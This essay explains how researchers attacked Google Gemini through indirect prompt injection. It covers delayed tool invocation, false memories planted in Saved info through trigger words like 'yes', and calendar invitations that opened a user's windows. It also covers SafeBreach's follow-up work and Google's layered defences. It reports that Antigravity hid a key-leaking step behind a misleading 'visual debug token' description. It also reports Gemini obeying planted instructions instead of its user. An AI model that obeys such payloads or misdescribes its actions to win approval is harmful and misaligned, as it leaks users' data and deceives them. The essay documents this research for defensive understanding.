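The image leak still worked after the first of these changes. On 17 June 2026, seven months after Antigravity's launch, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) showed that instructions on a web page could still make Antigravity leak a secret key through an image. Antigravity first asked the user for approval, which the user gave, but it described the step as generating a "visual debug token" and showed neither the command nor the destination.

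## Delayed tool invocation and false memories in Gemini

An image leak requires only that the model can write a link, but an attacker can do more if the model can also call tools. Tools are functions, such as searching Gmail or saving a memory, that run with the user's own access. The attacker can't open the victim's inbox, but a payload may get the victim's assistant to do it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Rehberger had already demonstrated it with ChatGPT's plugins when he tested Gemini, then still called Bard, in November 2023.

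Some of Google's tools, then called Extensions, were easy to trigger. A payload in, for example, an image the user wanted analysed could make the model search for flights, hotels or YouTube videos. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* shows four Extensions running in one go. The Workspace Extension, which reads a user's Gmail, Docs and Drive, did not run.

Rehberger concluded that Google had foreseen the attack. Once Gemini had read untrusted content, it would not call the Workspace Extension in the same conversation turn (one user message and the model's reply). He found this an interesting approach that other companies had not yet adopted. He inferred the rule from Gemini's behaviour, so it is unclear whether Google enforced it in software or trained the model to follow it.

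### An instruction that waits one turn

The restriction ended with the turn, but the text Gemini had read stayed in the chat context. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction in one turn and have it take effect in the next. Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation.

He tested it with an email. The payload told Gemini that the text before it was only an introduction and that the real content was a sentence it should print. That sentence told Gemini to wait for the user's next request, then search Drive for a document about cats and print it word for word. When the user asked for the email, the planted instruction entered the chat, and no protected tool ran. When the user sent another message, Gemini called the Workspace Extension, found the document and put its contents into the chat.

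Rehberger acknowledged that planting instructions or trigger words in a conversation was not a new idea. He wanted to know whether it would make a protected tool run without the user knowingly authorising it, and found that it did.

Rehberger reported the gap in November 2023 and published it in February 2024. Google had confirmed that it was tracking the issue, but he still didn't know how it planned to respond. He considered the impact limited at the time because the attack copied a private document into the victim's own chat, and Google had closed the image leak that could have sent it to an attacker. He warned that the impact would be high if someone found another way to leak data, or if Google gave Gemini a tool that could write data as well as read it.

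Google apparently saw little urgency either. According to Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory*, Google took no further steps against delayed tool invocation itself once there was no known way to get the data out.

### How Gemini came to believe its user was 102

Google later gave Gemini a tool that writes to Saved info, the long-term memory where it keeps facts about a user across conversations. At first only subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version, had this feature, so Rehberger bought a month's subscription in autumn 2024. The memory tool seemed to have the same protection as the Workspace Extension, and delayed tool invocation bypassed it in the same way.

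Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes the attack:

1. The user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. The document begins with a payload, and the rest is harmless.
2. Gemini writes an ordinary summary. Near the end, it adds the planted instruction, which is to save certain facts about the user if the user replies with one of a few common words.
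3. The reply closes with a question, also dictated by the payload. Gemini claims to know more about Einstein and asks whether the user would like to hear it.
4. The user answers "yes", and Gemini saves the facts.

Saved info now contained a nickname for Rehberger, an age of 102, a fondness for ice cream and cookies, and a belief that the earth is flat. He asked Gemini about his age to check that the false memories affected its answers.

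Google's defence depended on telling a document's instructions apart from the user's wishes. That distinction was blurred in the second turn, because the planted instruction was now part of Gemini's own previous reply and the newest message came from the user. The user said "yes" only to hear more about Einstein, but the word met the condition in the planted instruction, so Gemini treated saving the memories as something the user had just asked for.

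"No" was also a trigger word, so a user who turned down the offer would have ended up with the same false memories. The attacker only needed the user to reply with one of the trigger words. Rehberger compared this to phishing because the attacker must trick the user into continuing the conversation, which he thought would probably not be difficult.

### The case for and against a low rating

Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. Google rated both its likelihood and impact as low, the bottom of its scale for abuse reports, but wrote in the ticket that the product team might still fix the problem.

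Google explained the rating in a statement to Ars Technica, and Kowatek's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini's long-term memory* reposts the article. Google considered the likelihood low because an attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then into triggering the planted instruction. It considered the impact low because the memory feature had "limited impact on a user session". Google also said the attack was not a scalable way to abuse the product.

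The first reason has some merit. An attacker has to get a document to the victim, who then has to upload it and reply to Gemini. The victim could also notice the attack, because the planted instruction was visible in the summary and Gemini displays a notice whenever it stores a memory. The notice links to saved info, where the user can delete the false entry. But people often summarise documents that someone else wrote, and it isn't reckless to answer a chatbot's question. Rehberger thought many users would ignore the notice. He also expected planted instructions to become harder to spot as models wrote longer replies.

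Google's reason for the impact rating is weaker, because saved info is designed to outlast a session. A false memory can affect every later conversation until the user finds and removes it. A wrong age does little damage, but Rehberger told Ars Technica that a planted memory could also make an assistant withhold information, avoid certain subjects or misinform the user.

His earlier work on ChatGPT had shown that a planted memory could do much more harm. In September 2024, he planted one in ChatGPT's Mac app that made it send everything the user typed, and every reply, to an outside website. That attack relied on an image leak, and Gemini no longer had a known one. The lack of a known leak would have been a better argument for a low rating than the one Google gave, but only until someone found a new one.

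Rehberger wanted Gemini to ask for the user's confirmation before storing a memory and, more broadly, before using any sensitive tool once untrusted content was in the chat context. Google's original rule expired after one turn, but this requirement would last as long as the content remained in context. It would also let the user stop a false memory before Gemini saves it, whereas the notice appears only afterwards.

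Many conversations include outside content, so confirmation requests would be frequent, and people may start approving them without reading. In Antigravity, a user approved a step that leaked a secret key because the request's description of it was misleading. Confirmation would work better for memories because the request could show the text that Gemini is about to save, and most users would notice a false entry, such as one giving their age as 102.

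### From false memories to open windows

The same month Rehberger published the memory attack, three Israeli researchers told Google that the same technique could operate equipment in a user's home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put their payloads mainly in the titles of calendar invitations. The user would ask Gemini about upcoming events and then thank it. The thanks triggered the planted instruction, and Gemini opened the windows, started the boiler or switched on the lights.

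WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the demonstration in a Tel Aviv apartment, where the shutters on four windows rolled up together. The researchers believed this was the first hack of a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

Gemini already had safeguards meant to prevent one service from triggering another. A central model handled the conversation and passed tasks to specialised agents, such as one for Google Calendar and one for Google Home. Only the central model could start an agent, and each agent kept its context private. But the calendar agent had to return the user's events to the central model, including one whose title contained the payload. At the user's next message, the central model started the Google Home agent, which the safeguards allowed.

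Both developments that Rehberger had warned about in 2024 had now happened. Gemini had tools that could change things, including some outside the computer, and the Android version could leak data in a new way, by opening a web browser. The researchers demonstrated the leak with two invitations. The first made Gemini write a link containing the titles of the user's meetings, and the second made it open that link when the user said thanks. This sent six meeting titles to an outside server without using an image. In other demonstrations, Gemini deleted a calendar event, revealed the user's approximate location by opening a website, and started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video.

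Nassi and colleagues also rated the risk of their fourteen threats, using a method adapted from car security. They rated ten as high, very high or critical. The only one they rated low was disinformation through false memories, for which they relied on Rehberger's demonstration.

That result matches Google's rating, but the two assessments reached it differently. Nassi and colleagues considered the memory attack very likely and rated its impact negligible, the lowest category. But in their text they describe the psychological harm as minor, one step higher, which would have made the overall risk medium on their own scale.

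The disagreement about likelihood comes largely from what each side counted. The researchers averaged six scores: five for the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time, and one for how much the victim has to do. An attack that needs a laptop, an email address and less than a day's work scores highly, and the victim's part counts for only a sixth of the total. Google justified its low rating by pointing to the victim's part, since the attacker had to trick the user into summarising the document and then into triggering the planted instruction. For impact, the researchers considered financial, operational, safety and privacy harm but did not separately score how long the harm lasts, so Rehberger's main objection to Google's rating hardly affected theirs.

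Google disputed how practical the smart-home attacks were. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management for Google Workspace, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default settings for who could add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the attacks had also worked through an email subject or a document title. Wen said that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws and that real-world prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare".

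Google nevertheless responded far more forcefully to this research than to the memory report. It asked for 90 days to develop fixes, met the researchers and described its work as high priority. Its statement for the paper still called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of working attacks.

### Google's defences in layers

Google described its defences against prompt injection in June 2025. Separate machine learning models called content classifiers scan emails and files for malicious instructions and remove the affected content before Gemini uses it. Google also surrounds the content with reminders to do the user's task and ignore other instructions. Some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, require the user's confirmation. If a defence blocks something, the user sees a notice with a link to an explanation. These measures work alongside the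 restrictions on images and suspicious links.

A classifier can stop delayed tool invocation by keeping the payload out of the chat context. Confirmation works later, when Gemini is about to call the tool, however many turns have passed. The reminders are the least certain of these defences because they are only more text in the chat context.

According to Nassi and colleagues, these defences were either not yet in place or ineffective when they carried out their attacks. In response to their report, Google extended confirmations to potentially risky actions that involve Workspace data, several applications or device control. Google did not mention saved info. The researchers had proposed a stricter rule that would stop Gemini from updating saved info after using a tool that brought in outside data. They also suggested running a request twice, with and without the outside data, and asking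 the user to confirm if the results differed.

Google DeepMind had meanwhile been trying to make the model itself more resistant to prompt injection. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that training Gemini on examples of attacks made it harder to manipulate without noticeably harming its other abilities. They do not consider such training sufficient, because nobody can list every possible attack in advance. Defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks often failed when the attacker made small changes to get around them.

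Shi and colleagues also found that models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. Gemini 2.5 followed the invisible text in Jules more often than earlier models had, which fits this pattern. The researchers therefore recommend defences at every level of a product, from the model to the application and the hardware it runs on.

The researchers' main test, like the earlier one with a passport number and an email agent, checks only for an immediate leak, so a payload that waited for the user's next message would count as a failed attack. They also tested the model without the confirmations and other safeguards in Google's products.

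### Whether the defences held

The security company SafeBreach, where Yair works, tried again after Google's changes, this time with payloads in message notifications that Gemini's voice assistant read to the user. A voice assistant suits an attack that needs a reply, because it opens the microphone whenever it asks a question. But SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that the plain form of delayed tool invocation failed in every attempt. Gemini refused to open a window when the user replied "yes" or "thanks" after a planted instruction.

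Gemini did open the window when the user asked directly or answered "yes" to Gemini's question about it. SafeBreach inferred that Google now compared the user's reply with Gemini's previous message to check whether the reply made sense as approval. Such a check would have caught the Einstein attack, because the question was about Einstein and the action was saving a memory.

SafeBreach found a way around the new defences and reported it on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks.

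Before that fix, SafeBreach had also made Gemini save a false name to its long-term memory and schedule a task that would read the user's recent messages every evening. The memory belonged to the user's account, so a payload on a phone could also affect Gemini on the user's computer, tablet or smart speaker. This makes persistence more serious than Google's comment about a single session suggests.

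In SafeBreach's earlier research, plain delayed tool invocation had worked on the other tools but not on saved info or scheduled tasks. The team suspected that those features had a stricter check. Google may therefore have tightened the memory tool soon after Rehberger's report, despite the low rating. The versions of Gemini may also have differed, since Rehberger had used the web application. His post does not mention a fix.

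In March 2026, Rehberger returned to the technique in a talk at the [un]prompted security conference. The abstract, published in Thinkst's *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), lists delayed tool invocation among tricks that "bypass existing mitigations" and announces previously undisclosed attacks on Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. AI Era's *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), a summary based on a transcript, says that one demonstration used a document's title to make a Google Home speaker play a message, bypassing the fix for the calendar attacks. The summary wrongly presents the technique as new and doesn't say when Rehberger ran the test, so it is weak evidence about whether Google's November 2025 defences still held.

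According to AI Era, Rehberger said in the talk that Google's original restriction was a step in the right direction and that preventing certain kinds of tools from running in sequence could work. Google was using rules of this sort by April 2026. Gavish describes a central system that controls which tools Gemini may call, which may follow one another and when the user must confirm. Google can change these rules through a settings update, which is faster than retraining a model. The company tests improvements by running simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with the defence switched on and off, but Gavish gives no success rates for those attacks.
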